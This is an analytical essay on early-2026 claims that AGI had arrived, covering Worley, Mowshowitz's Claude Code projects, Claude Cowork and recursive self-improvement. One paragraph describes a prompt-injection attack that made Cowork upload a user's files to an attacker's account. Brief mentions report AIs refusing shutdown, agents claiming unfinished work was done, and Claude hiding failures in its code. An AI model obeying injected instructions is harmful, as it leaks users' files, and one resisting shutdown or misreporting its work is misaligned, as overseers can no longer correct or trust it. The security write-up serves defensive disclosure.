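Worley thinks it is hard to deny that the two models meet the first three. He concedes that the fourth is debatable, since he can make a peanut butter sandwich and they can't. But he attributes this more to the harness than to the models, and is confident they could make one with a few weeks' work and some advances in robotics, perhaps using millions of tokens.

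Worley calls the result "minimum viable AGI", adapting "minimum viable product", the start-up term for the simplest version of something that people can use. He means a system just general enough for the label to start to make sense. It doesn't need a body, full perception or a complete solution to continual learning, which people often include in AGI. Worley wonders whether he should have declared it earlier, perhaps when Claude Code came out, but says the earlier models were worse on all four criteria. His post therefore gives only limited support to the claims about Opus 4.5, which he doesn't mention.

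His fourth criterion requires only an "attempt" and sets no success rate, which makes it closer to Emerging AGI, where Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT in 2023, than to Competent AGI. Brown's agents, for example, attempted a graphical interface about a dozen times without producing the one he wanted.

The sandwich example also makes the remaining failures look more physical than they are. One commenter wrote that Opus 4.6 still couldn't do many kinds of *mental* task, and suggested finding one's way through an abstract subject with poor feedback as a better example. A year earlier, the commenter had thought Opus 4 could plan and reflect in general because it did both so well in code, but then saw it become confused by anything slightly unfamiliar. Todd gives more concrete examples, none of which a robot arm would help with. He says the models are worse than almost all humans at running anything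 that takes more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and at managing a vending machine when someone is trying to scam them. They also can't match children at Pokémon.

Another commenter couldn't get a model to follow numbered instructions for extracting and reformatting sections of books, and suspected that Worley was mistaking a model plus a patient human guiding it for AGI. The failure is weaker evidence against Worley's claim because the commenter used Google's Gemini 3.1, which wasn't one of the models Worley had named. But Worley's description of his own practice fits the suspicion fairly well. He gives the model several hundred lines of standing instructions and a prompt of a few hundred words. The model then completes many software tasks in one go, and can keep working for hours or days if the objective is clear and measurable.

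### A spectrum with no threshold

"Just general enough" implies a threshold, but some readers denied that AGI has one. One reader called AGI "a cloud of things" and said that debating whether it is here wastes time. Another compared it to a house, saying that it makes sense to ask which direction the house is in from across the city, but not from inside it.

Worley replied that people can disagree about the boundary of a concept and still find it useful. He meant his phrase to describe the stage when it is reasonable to call something AGI but not everyone will agree. This is a fair answer, since many useful words, such as "adult" and "city", have disputed boundaries. But it weakens the claim in his title, because "AGI is here" then means only that one may reasonably call something AGI.

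A third commenter drew a sharp line between AGI and narrow AI, counting a system as narrow if a typical person can do even one computer task that it can't. This rule is simple to apply, but by the same reasoning a person who can't do one typical task would lack general intelligence. Todd's position is more workable. He agrees that generality and capability are continuous and that any line is arbitrary, but he thinks the human level is the natural place to draw it. A system below that level remains a tool, while one that can do almost everything people can do is more like an addition to the workforce and could have effects such as explosive economic growth.

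Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that it has become hard to say when AI counts as AGI because its abilities are very uneven. She expects it to meet different definitions of AGI at widely separated times. If AI had advanced smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimp and then a human, it might have met them at about the same time. She notes that serious people announced AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

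### Learning that lasts

Worley set aside continual learning, which several critics considered the most important missing ability. One commenter argued that it was probably linked to the other big weakness, long tasks, because agents fail at these largely when they run out of context. The commenter said that looking things up in files and summarising old text "only get you so far". They also thought that making models bigger wouldn't help, since the limit is in the design, and that a good solution might take six months or six years.

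Other readers thought a partial solution already existed. One suggested that a group of agents that update their own notes and instructions, with one planning and another watching for loops, might learn well enough to count as minimum viable. That reader didn't fully trust the idea because they were puzzled that it hadn't happened sooner. Someone else called AGI "latent", meaning that no existing model was AGI by itself but one with a sufficiently advanced harness would be.

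Todd rejects this argument. He thinks some of the gaps are in raw skill. Even if they weren't, he says, building the right software around a model is a big part of the challenge, and if nobody has built it yet, we don't yet have AGI. That seems right as an answer to the claim that we already have AGI, but it wouldn't show that the missing software is hard to build.

GPT-6 Astra's results on Chollet's games give some support to both sides. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a second harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. Better memory added 37 points with no change to the model, much as the people who called AGI latent would have predicted. But Forrester points out that "the learning dies with the run". After mastering a game, the model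 would start the next run without the experience that a human player would retain.

### Whether the label works as a warning

Worley hoped that using the word would wake some people up and get them to act to reduce the risk of human extinction. A commenter who shared his concern thought it would have the opposite effect, because people who hear that AGI has arrived but see ordinary life going on will feel underwhelmed and may ignore later warnings. The commenter preferred to show people what AI could do three years ago, last year and last month, and considered that progress alarming whatever one calls it.

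Todd makes a similar point when he calls the claim "rhetorically deflationary", because if AGI is such a big deal and is already here, people will ask why things aren't crazier. He expects things to get much wilder once systems meet the stricter definitions, and he wants people to be ready. Sloan wants the deflationary effect because he hopes that calling today's models AGI will end the talk of imminent transformation. Worley makes the same claim but hopes for the opposite reaction, and the claim is unlikely to produce both reactions in the same audience.

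In his follow-up, *What to Do About AGI*, Worley (2026) partly conceded the point, saying that people needn't call it AGI if they don't want to. He wanted them to know that AIs have refused to shut down, can pursue an objective continually and can exploit weaknesses in computer systems. He then wanted them to press their governments for policies that give safety research more time. This is close to what his critic had recommended. But he also wrote that these systems, though still too unreliable to be a serious threat, would probably become one after "a few more weeks" and another round of improvements. Warnings with such short deadlines are the most likely to damage a writer's credibility.

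Nobody in the discussion had evidence about how readers react. Researchers could collect some with a survey, telling one group that AGI has arrived, showing another the dated list of abilities, and asking both a few months later how seriously they take the next warning.

### Moving goalposts

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. The four come from philosophy, computer science and linguistics, and they are writing about today's AI in general. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent. They accuse sceptics of retreating after each new success and always predicting failure just beyond what AI has achieved, which they call "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

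Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that such claims confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. They say that flexibility has historically been central to the idea of AGI and, if they are right, they are keeping to the original standard.

In their 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, written before language models, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin loosely described AGI as a system with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control. Such a system can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts and learn to solve new ones that it didn't know about when it was created. The best systems of January 2026 met part of this description.

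| Part of the 2007 description | Systems of January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Solves varied complex problems in varied contexts | Met, at least for problems in text and code |
| Learns to solve problems unknown at its creation | Partly met: an agent could work out an unfamiliar home automation system, but kept only what it wrote down, and models still scored about 1% on Chollet's new games in March |
| Autonomous self-control | Partly met: Claude Code could choose dozens of steps by itself, but often needed someone to steer it |
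| Self-understanding | Mostly unmet: agents announced that they had finished when they hadn't, and Todd says models judge their own confidence worse than almost all humans |

Sceptics who objected in January that the models didn't retain what they learned or recognise their own limits were therefore using requirements almost twenty years old. Enthusiasts can fairly reply that what the first row describes was once a distant goal, and that people stopped being impressed by it soon after it was achieved.

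Forrester accuses Gary Marcus of moving the goalposts for AGI. That charge requires an earlier statement by Marcus of what would count, and he had helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. But after Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" in September, Marcus pointed to ten requirements from a bet. Forrester thinks several of them describe something closer to superintelligence. If so, the complaint against Marcus is reasonable, but it doesn't affect the definition he helped write.

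People can also loosen their criteria for AGI to fit what models can already do. Worley wrote in 2026, after seeing what the models could do, the criteria he says he would "probably" have given in 2018. Forrester avoided this problem by publishing its criteria in August 2025, and it now says that GPT-6 Astra meets those for the first stage, "competent AGI". But that stage only requires a system to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is a strange standard for general intelligence.

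## Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees but grants the claims a point

Zvi Mowshowitz writes Don't Worry About the Vase, a weekly newsletter on AI, and thinks that advanced AI could kill everyone. In early January 2026 he collected many of the holiday posts, including Dean Ball's and McKay Wrigley's, in a long guide to Claude Code. He noted that people were calling the tool AGI "in various senses" and replied, "I centrally don't agree, but they definitely have a point."

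He didn't argue for either his disagreement or his concession, and went straight on to ways to install Claude Code. His reasons have to come from the rest of the guide, his newsletters from the same weeks and an interview he gave after Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

### What it means to disagree "centrally"

Mowshowitz seems to use "centrally" to distinguish what people chiefly mean by AGI from looser senses of the word, though he may have meant only "on the whole", in which case his choice of word matters less. Someone who calls an electric bicycle a motorbike similarly has a point, since it has two wheels and a motor, but most people who ask for a motorbike want something they can ride on a motorway. According to RealClearBooks, AGI usually means programs that can match or exceed people at most economically valuable tasks. OpenAI's charter sets a slightly higher bar, requiring a system to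 outperform people. A coding agent that completed 3.75% of a set of freelance projects is far from meeting either definition.

Mowshowitz's guide suggests two senses in which he would grant that Claude Code is AGI, though he never listed them. One is the breadth of what it can do on a computer, which Deepfates had in mind when defining AGI as a computer that can use the computer. Mowshowitz used Claude Code to manage his notes, search an archive of everything he had written and, increasingly, handle his email. One morning he asked it for someone's contact details, and it found them in a stored insurance certificate, where he was sure he would never have found them himself. It did this small task without anyone having programmed it to search insurance papers for contact details.

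The other sense is closer to Wrigley's "agi for devs", a tool so much better than earlier ones that it changes how people work. Mowshowitz wrote that Claude Code had "crossed the critical thresholds" and that it was becoming unacceptable to use only chatbots, but he warned readers that Wrigley is often super excited.

He also distinguished between how much time the agent saved and how clever it was. Jake Eaton had given Claude Code the raw data from his PhD, which had taken him three months to analyse and write up. With a short prompt, it recreated about a third of the work in 20 minutes. Mowshowitz commented that nothing it did was particularly impressive on close inspection, but that the time saved was. This may sum up his view, because a system can save a month of skilled work by doing many ordinary things quickly, and users will notice the time saved more than how ordinary the work was.

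### A browser extension that worked

Mowshowitz tried Claude Code on two of his own programming projects. The more successful was a Chrome extension that automates the chores of publishing his newsletter. It builds a table of contents with working links, removes blank sections, and copies a finished post to WordPress and Twitter. It can also turn a tweet into a formatted quotation with a link to the original.

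He had built some of the core functions earlier in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, by reading a lot of the code and fixing it by hand. He got stuck when he tried to add more, and got stuck again with Google's coding tool Antigravity and its Gemini 3 model. With Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, "suddenly everything started working", usually on the first or second try.

This is better evidence than most of that winter's success stories, because he had tried the same project with other tools and failed. But it doesn't show whether the model or the harness was responsible, since he changed both at once. He thought the model worked far better in Claude Code than in Cursor. Another user suggested that Anthropic now trains its models specifically to work in Claude Code, which would explain this. Yet Mowshowitz was unimpressed when researchers working with Meta announced a new harness and called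 harnesses at least as important as models. The new harness had raised Opus 4.5's score on a hard coding benchmark only from 52% to 54.3%. He could have separated the two causes by running Opus 4.5 in Cursor on the features that the earlier models had failed to build.

He estimated that the extension saved him about ten minutes a day, or some 60 hours a year, and said the gains were accelerating. But he wrote that Claude Code was still reducing his visible output because he was spending so much time organising files and preparing, though he expected this to change. His figures are much more modest than the tenfold gain Andrej Karpathy imagined, and probably more useful to someone deciding whether to try the tool, since he also reported the time he spent on setup.

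### A betting model that didn't

The other project was to rebuild Aikido, his old handicapping system, which estimates how good each team is so that a bettor can spot games where the bookmaker's odds are wrong. Claude Code quickly produced something that "kind of worked", and it was excellent at finding and downloading the data, which used to take him a lot of effort. Then enough different things went wrong that he gave up on vibe coding the system (having an AI write the software from plain-language requests without reading the code). He called the field too adversarial and too sensitive to mistakes.

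A small bug can turn a profitable betting model into a losing one. Suppose a bettor must stake $110 to win $100, so 52.4% of bets have to win to break even. A model that picks winners 54% of the time makes an average of $3.40 per bet. If a bug lowers that to 52%, the model loses an average of 80 cents per bet, and it takes roughly 2,500 bets to tell the drop from bad luck. If the bug makes the program overrate one team, the bookmaker's odds on that team will look attractive every week, so the program will bet most often on the games it misjudges most.

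A mistake in the browser extension is much less harmful, since a broken link is visible at once and takes a minute to report. The two projects therefore suggest that Claude Code did well where its user could see errors and tolerate them. Thane Ruthenis had instead attributed his own success and failure to how novel the work was. That explanation fits Aikido less well, because Mowshowitz had already built it once. He planned to recover the program and its data from an old computer and have Claude work from those. This would change the job from writing new code to improving existing code, which other users had also found the agent better at.

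Mowshowitz blamed himself for not guiding the agent closely. In *AI #151*, his newsletter of mid-January, he wrote that on hard tasks good vibe coders are 10 or 100 times better than mediocre ones. Ruthenis had also written, before his second project, that building anything complicated took significant technical expertise. If they are right, much of the ability behind a difficult project is the user's, which is a good reason to deny that the agent alone is AGI. Mowshowitz also generalised from Aikido, citing Noam Brown's poker solver in support. He said that people who work in detail in a field they know well discover that they can trust the results only so far.

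### Trust and responsibility

Mowshowitz wrote repeatedly that month about the need for trust. He was "not zero scared" to let Claude Code act on his main email account instead of only reading it, though he thought the gains were worth the risk. Google had just announced an AI inbox for Gmail, and he pointed out that such a product mostly doesn't work unless the user can trust it not to miss anything. If it finds only 95% of the important messages, the user still has to read every message.

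He also discussed an argument by Seb Krier about why companies had deployed so few agents. A company whose agent makes a mistake takes the blame, legally and in the press, but often gets little of the benefit when the agent does well. Mowshowitz concluded that an agent dealing with the public may have to be 10 or 100 times better to make up for this. He added that people using Claude Code for themselves can start at once, because they can't sue themselves over its mistakes.

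This helps explain how a tool could amaze individuals that winter and still do very little of the economy's work. It also weakens one argument against the AGI claims. If companies hold software to a much higher standard than their staff, they might not use an agent even if it were as reliable as a person, so slow adoption alone is weak evidence about ability. The failures with Aikido are better evidence, since legal concerns played no part in them.

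### More than a tireless employee

Mowshowitz expects advanced AI to be far more capable than Claude Code. Discussing jobs in January, he wrote that a "never sleeping, top performing generalist is only the start of it". People could also make unlimited copies of such a worker and run them in parallel, and it would have limitless memory and work much faster than a human. He thought almost no one could really understand what this would mean. In his view, even comparing AI to an employee forces it into a shape that is "very much not its ideal or final form".

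Opus 4.5 already had some of these properties. It never slept, Anthropic could run as many copies as it had computers for, and it wrote code faster than people do. But it lacked limitless memory and, above all, wasn't a top-performing generalist. The list doesn't help much in deciding whether a system is AGI, because software has several of these properties by default. It does explain why Mowshowitz would hesitate to call something AGI when it saved him ten minutes a day.

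He seems to have set a higher bar for memory than some of the enthusiasts did. He was delighted with CLAUDE.md, the file of standing instructions, which he said "just works because files work". But when a widely read article announced that continual learning had been solved, he replied that this would be news to him. In *AI #151* he quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said it would be a huge advance if working with a model were like working with a skilled employee after six months on the job, instead of always in their first hour.

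### Around 2030, and the "middle game"

Around New Year, Mowshowitz moved his main forecast from 2029 to about 2030, with wide error bars. The forecast is for what he calls "High Weirdness", when AI transforms the world or possibly kills everyone. It dates the consequences of very advanced AI, so someone could accept it and still think that AGI had arrived in December. He found the advances of 2025 very impressive, but on balance slightly slower than he had expected.

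Timothy Lee, Ball's podcast partner, pointed out that AI revenue was still a tiny share of the economy and that technologies often take ten years or more to spread. Mowshowitz replied that AI would take much less time at current growth rates. He cited Ryan Greenblatt's figures, which put general-purpose AI revenue at 0.25% of US GDP and tripling every year. If that continued, it would reach 2.25% after two years and nearly 7% after three.

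He had moved his date later, as had the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the scenario "AI 2027". The group soon reversed course, and in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

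Mowshowitz's tone changed too, though he didn't give a new forecast year. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi's Mic Works!*, the host Nathan Labenz suggested that AI had gone from the end of the beginning to the beginning of the end. Mowshowitz thought it was only "the beginning of the middle game". He said humans had stopped writing the code and each round of progress was coming faster, but the world hadn't been transformed and people still controlled the process. He guessed, without working it out carefully, that AI was adding 0.5 to 1 percent to economic growth.

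Mowshowitz had said that even if GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 were the best models anyone ever built, people would still be vastly underestimating what was coming. Ball had told Greenblatt much the same in December and took it as a reason to call the system AGI, but Mowshowitz reserved the term for something larger.

Mowshowitz explained what he was waiting for by comparing coding agents to "centaur chess", in which a human and a computer play as a team. For some years such teams could beat the best programs, until the programs became so strong that the human had little to add. He said that a person with a coding agent was now far better than the best person alone, but that the agent on its own "doesn't do anything". This is an exaggeration, since Claude Code could carry out dozens of steps without help, but somebody did have to decide what was worth doing. He thought the endgame would begin when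 AIs largely ran their own development and it no longer mattered much which humans a company employed. He cited Meta and xAI as evidence that it still mattered, because they were spending enormously on computing power and, in his view, falling further behind for lack of talent.

### Whether the position is stable

Mowshowitz rejected the claim in January 2026 without needing an exact definition of AGI. Opus 4.5 fell well short on nearly every strict definition, so a vague idea of the term's central meaning was enough.

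Mowshowitz could say the same of almost any later model, because he marks no point between a useful coding agent and the endgame at which he would start using the word AGI. Each new system will strengthen the enthusiasts' case, but he could still reject their central claim. The endgame, an AI industry that no longer needs its researchers, would be well beyond most definitions of AGI, and Hendrycks and colleagues treat that ability as a separate thing altogether.

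The readers of *AGI is Here* who denied that AGI has a threshold would say Mowshowitz is right not to specify one. That is reasonable when people only want to describe a system. It works less well when a contract or law depends on whether AGI has arrived, or when a system is close enough to the line that informed people disagree.

By September some people thought a system had got that close. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether the new model met the definition. To test it, users could follow Mowshowitz's comparison with chess and give the same ordinary office work to the agent alone and to the agent with a skilled person, then count the occupations in which the person still makes the result much better.

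## Claude Code writes Claude Cowork, and some call it recursive self-improvement

Mowshowitz thought the endgame would begin when AIs largely ran their own development. Some people saw a first sign of this on 12 January 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who don't program. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and leads its team, said that Claude Code had written "pretty much all" of Cowork. Several commentators called this recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the AI that makes the next round of improvements, so gains can compound. This is different from claiming that Claude Code is AGI, but if it were true, better systems would soon follow and the argument over Opus 4.5 would matter much less.

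### What Anthropic released

A Cowork user chooses a folder on their computer and describes a task in an ordinary chat window. Claude makes a plan, then reads, edits and creates files in the folder until it has finished. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) suggests having it sort and rename a messy downloads folder, or turn a pile of screenshots into a list of expenses. Anthropic had noticed customers already using Claude Code for such things. According to VentureBeat, Cherny had seen people use it to research holidays, cancel subscriptions, recover wedding photos from a hard drive and control an oven.

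Cowork is mostly Claude Code with a less intimidating interface. It runs in a virtual machine, which keeps the agent away from the rest of the computer. Willison (2026), who tried it on the first day, wrote that the difference between the two was "not a lot". He asked Cowork which of his recent blog drafts were closest to being ready. It found 46 drafts, ran 44 searches to see which ones he had already published, and recommended three. One had already appeared elsewhere, but he still considered it a good answer.

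### How the team built it in ten days

Felix Rieseberg, whose team built Cowork, said they had "sprinted" at it for a week and a half. In Business News Orange County's *Anthropic says its buzzy new Claude Cowork tool was mostly built by AI* (2026), a reprint of a Business Insider report, he says the developers met in person to decide on the architecture and the product, and that each then ran three to eight copies of Claude at once to write features, fix bugs or look into possible solutions. In Axios' *Anthropic's viral new work tool wrote itself* (2026), he says the team spent more time on product and architecture decisions than on writing individual lines of code.

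The team also built on a lot of earlier work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code* mentions earlier prototypes and the "extensive foundation" that Claude Code provided. Rieseberg later asked people to remember this when they cite the ten days. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Why Anthropic Thinks AI Should Have Its Own Computer*, he said that people at Anthropic had been making prototypes of this kind for at least a year and a half, and that his team picked the right pieces out of them. They never considered rebuilding Claude Code. He compared reusing it to making a website with existing libraries instead of writing everything from scratch.

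"Pretty much all" therefore seems to mean the new code that connected these pieces and gave them an interface. AI also wrote much of the older code, since Claude Code had been writing most of itself for some time, but people had spent more than a year deciding what that code should do.

We can only work out the speedup from the ten days if we know how long the same additions would have taken by hand. The agents made the team about nine times faster if the work would otherwise have taken three months, and three times faster if it would have taken one.

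### The state of the product at launch

Anthropic called Cowork a research preview, and Cherny described it as "early and raw". At first it was available only on Macs, to people on the Max plan, which costs $100 to $200 a month. Mowshowitz's *Claude Coworks* quotes Tibor Blaho's list of its limitations, which included having no memory between sessions and needing the app to stay open while Claude worked. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, told Axios that he could work in only one folder at a time and that the interface was a little confusing. Some weeks later, Rocket Drew reported in *I Built a Word-a-Day App With Anthropic's Cowork* that building the app had taken a lot of work.

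Anthropic released the Windows version on 10 February, 29 days after the launch. That is nearly three times the ten days the team took to build the original, although they were presumably doing other work too. This suggests that the original was quick to build partly because the right components were ready, and that Anthropic couldn't build everything at that pace.

Two days after the launch, the security firm PromptArmor showed how an attacker could use Cowork to steal files through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the AI in a document or web page it will read. Cowork lets the agent send data only to approved internet addresses, but Willison explains that these include the address programmers use to reach Anthropic's own services. The hidden instructions contain a key to the attacker's Anthropic account and tell the agent to upload the user's files to that account, where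 the attacker can download them. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was changing the virtual machine to restrict access to files.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* traces this flaw to a known weakness in the environment where Claude runs code, which Anthropic had not fixed before it built Cowork, so the flaw shouldn't be blamed on code that Claude wrote in a hurry. The team saved time by reusing that environment but also inherited the weakness. People, rather than Claude, decided to offer the result to users who were less likely than programmers to notice an attack.

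### Simon Smith and Alberto Romero

Simon Smith, who leads generative AI at Klick Health, posted that Claude Code had written all of Cowork, omitting Cherny's qualifier "pretty much". He asked whether everyone could now agree that "we're in at least somewhat of a recursive improvement loop". The word "somewhat" makes this second claim quite modest.

The writer Alberto Romero made a longer case in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Claude Code Coded Claude Cowork*. He wrote that people had argued for years about AI that improves itself, but always about hypothetical future systems. Now an AI tool had written a whole product, which brought the tool's way of working to a much bigger market. He wrote that "the loop, however modest, is closed", though he allowed that Cowork might not be improving recursively yet.

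Romero then asks whether the loop is closed. He doubts that anyone, even at Anthropic, knows how much of Cowork came from the developers' instructions, taste and judgment. He adds that somebody had to realise people would want such a product. He calls the project "a home game" because the engineers knew their tools and the code was presumably well organised. Claude might do much worse with unfamiliar code and colleagues.

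Rieseberg's account supports these doubts, because people made all the large decisions. How much that matters depends on the definition. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." Cowork doesn't meet that definition if people planned its architecture, even in a single meeting.

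But gains could compound even with people involved at every step. Suppose a new version of a tool makes its developers 20% faster, so they build the next version sooner, and that version makes them 20% faster again. This would be a recursive improvement loop in Smith's sense, and potentially an important one. The more serious objection to Smith is that Cowork doesn't make Anthropic's developers much better at building the next Claude.

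### What the AI is improving

The word "loop" covers several kinds of work by AI on AI, and they have very different consequences.

| What happens | Example | What gets better | How much it helps with the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool writes another product | Claude Code writes Cowork | Software for office work | Very little |
| A tool writes its own next version | Claude Code writes Claude Code | The harness | Somewhat, if developers work faster in the new harness |
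| A model helps produce a better model | A model finds faults in its own training | The model | Possibly a great deal |

Claude Code wrote Cowork, which sorts people's downloads, but sorting downloads doesn't make Claude Code any better at programming. Cowork subscriptions help pay for computing power to train the next model, but the same is true of any profitable product.

Cowork did soon start to help with its own development. Within the first week, Rieseberg noticed that he was reading through crash reports, choosing the bugs that looked fixable and telling Claude to fix them, so he had Cowork choose the bugs too. It now reads the list, sets aside crashes that the operating system probably caused, writes a file of instructions for each of the others, and starts a Claude Code session on each one while he goes to his next meeting. This saves a skilled engineer a tedious job every morning.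 It makes the software more stable but doesn't make Claude more capable, and there is less to gain as the list gets shorter.

One of the podcast's hosts, who goes by swyx, described a similar process in his own work. He had Cowork upload meeting recordings to YouTube, then had it save the procedure as a skill, which is a file of reusable instructions. Later he had it replace most of the clicking with a program. Each round made the next upload easier, so the improvement did build on itself, but it will stop once the uploads need no attention.

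### Claude Code's work on itself

Claude Code had been writing its own next versions for months, which was better evidence of self-improvement than Cowork. On 27 December Cherny posted his figures for the previous thirty days, which Willison reproduces. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had written every line of his 259 pull requests (packages of changes to a program). The pull requests added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000, so most of the work evidently replaced existing code.

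Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, compared Cherny's own figure with those for Claude Code and the whole company. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code, and that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the code across the company. By June, according to Fortune (2026), Cherny was saying "Claude Code, 100% written by Claude Code."

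OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had reached a similar point by early February. Tibo of OpenAI said that it "pretty much builds itself", with a team helping and supervising it. Mowshowitz quoted him under the heading "Welcome To The Takeoff" in *Claude Code #4*, an issue of his newsletter.

This is self-improvement in a literal sense, but Claude Code rewrites only its harness, and the weights of Opus 4.5 stay the same however many times it does so. For example, according to the same issue of the newsletter, the Claude Code team improved the program's start-up time by 40% and cut its memory use by 32% to 68% in 24 hours. These are good results for a day's work, and users will notice them, but they don't change the code the program writes.

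Other changes to the harness do speed up development, such as those that let one person supervise eight sessions without losing track. But models did not have a significantly longer time horizon in Claude Code than in METR's simpler harness, so a slightly better version of Claude Code can hardly start an explosion of progress. METR's measure does not, however, capture what a developer gains from running many agents at once.

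Software has also helped to build itself for decades. A compiler is a program that translates code into instructions for the processor, and programmers routinely use one version of a compiler to compile the next. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar disagreement about the use of AI in AI research generally. Some observers expect it to lead to full automation and rapid progress, while others see "a mundane extension of existing software tools". The comparison with compilers favours the second view, but only up to a point, because a compiler translates what a programmer has written, whereas Claude Code decides much of what to write.

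### When a model works on its successor

The loop that could change AI most is models helping to produce better models, because a better model can improve every part of the next round, including the research. Cowork is only slightly connected to this loop. Rieseberg said that his team tests Cowork on typical office tasks, such as ones from finance and law, and that Anthropic uses such tests in training, so Cowork can supply exercises for later models. But people choose the exercises and run the training, and nobody who called Cowork recursive mentioned this.

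OpenAI made a much more relevant claim on 5 February, when it announced that its new model GPT-5.3-Codex had been "instrumental in creating itself", according to Zero Shot Press' *The Recursive Loop*. Its developers had used it to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose problems in its tests. This work helped produce the model, so it is a partial case of the loop that matters most, in which AI helps build better AI. But it doesn't show whether using the model this way made it better or only sped up its development.

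### Holly Elmore's criticism of Mowshowitz

If these loops are dangerous, perhaps people shouldn't promote the tools. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, criticised Mowshowitz for his enthusiasm about Claude Code, which she called a "recursively self-improving agent". David Manheim, who works on risks from AI, defended him. Manheim saw nothing wrong with one person using Claude Code personally or being excited about its abilities, so long as the excitement didn't extend to potentially dangerous kinds of self-improvement.

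Mowshowitz agreed with Manheim, but accepted part of the criticism. He admitted that his guide should have shown some awareness of where advanced coding agents lead "once they start self-improving in earnest", and he thought it valuable that Elmore makes the basic point clearly. He still saw no contradiction between believing that recursive self-improvement would probably get everyone killed and telling people to take full advantage of Claude Code. One of his readers agreed, but saw "an obvious tension" and asked him to write about how to handle it.

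Elmore's description is literally accurate, because Claude Code does write most of its own code. But self-improvement becomes dangerous when a model produces much better models, and she doesn't distinguish between the two. Mowshowitz does with the words "in earnest", and judging by the evidence from January, he was right that the dangerous stage had not begun.

Manheim's defence is less complete because it covers only people who use the tool and enjoy it, and Mowshowitz had also published a long guide urging others to use it. If the guide led 1,000 readers to pay $100 a month for a year, Anthropic would have received $1.2 million. That is small compared with what a leading model costs to train, so it probably made little difference to the danger. Mowshowitz's best defence is therefore that the effect is small and the benefit to readers is large, but neither claim follows from the absence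 of a contradiction.

### How much faster coding speeds up everything else

Simple arithmetic shows why it matters whether gains compound. Suppose writing code is half the work of building a product, and an agent makes that half ten times faster. The other half, which includes deciding what to build, testing it with users and agreeing on a design, takes as long as before. A job that took 1 unit of time now takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 units, so the whole job is about 1.8 times faster (1/0.55).

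Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If coding is half the work (*p* = 0.5), the overall speedup can never exceed 2, even if the code appears instantly. Coding's share of the work matters more than how much faster the coding gets. The same tenfold speedup in coding makes the whole about 3.6 times faster if coding is 80% of the work, but only about 1.2 times faster if it is 20%.

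After the speedup in the first example, coding takes up only 9% of the remaining time (0.05 of 0.55). This fits Rieseberg's remark that his team spent more time on decisions than on lines of code. Tibo likewise said that the bottleneck for Codex had become how fast people could help and supervise. Both remarks are what one would expect after a large, one-time gain in coding speed.

If each round of improvement makes *all* the work 20% faster, including the work on the next round, then after five rounds the work goes about 2.5 times as fast (1.2⁵), and it keeps accelerating. The table compares this with the single tenfold gain and with a case in between, where only the coding half gets 20% faster each round.

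| Rounds | Coding ten times faster, once | Coding 20% faster each round | All work 20% faster each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 38 |

The single gain is ahead for the first three rounds, so a large early speedup isn't evidence that an explosion is coming. The middle column is perhaps closest to a coding agent that keeps improving itself. Its gains compound, but only within the coding half, so the total approaches 2 but never reaches it. The total can grow past 2 only if AI also speeds up the decisions.

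Rieseberg gives some reason to think that it can. He said his colleagues used to write memos and specifications before choosing between designs, but now they build all the candidates quickly, try them on a small group of people and keep the best. If this makes the other half of the work twice as fast, the overall speedup in the first example is 1/(0.25 + 0.05), or about 3.3. But building every candidate won't always help. Jaana Dogan's colleagues at Google had already built several versions of their orchestrator and still couldn't agree on one.

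Assuming a steady 20% gain per round is also optimistic. Improvements usually get harder to find, and if each round brings only half the gain of the one before, the work is about 1.4 times faster after five rounds and never reaches 1.5 times. Mistakes can also compound. One of Mowshowitz's readers complained that Claude goes to great lengths to hide failures in the code it writes, where a good program would stop and report them. If hidden bugs from earlier rounds slow the developers down by 5% in each round, the gain per round falls from 20% to 14%, and after five rounds the work is about 1.9 times faster instead of 2.5.

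### Evidence that would settle it

Most reports gave the share of code that AI writes, but you can't tell from that figure whether a gain happened once or is compounding. The share can't go above 100%, which Cherny had reached for his own work by December, so any later acceleration would have to show up in a different measure.

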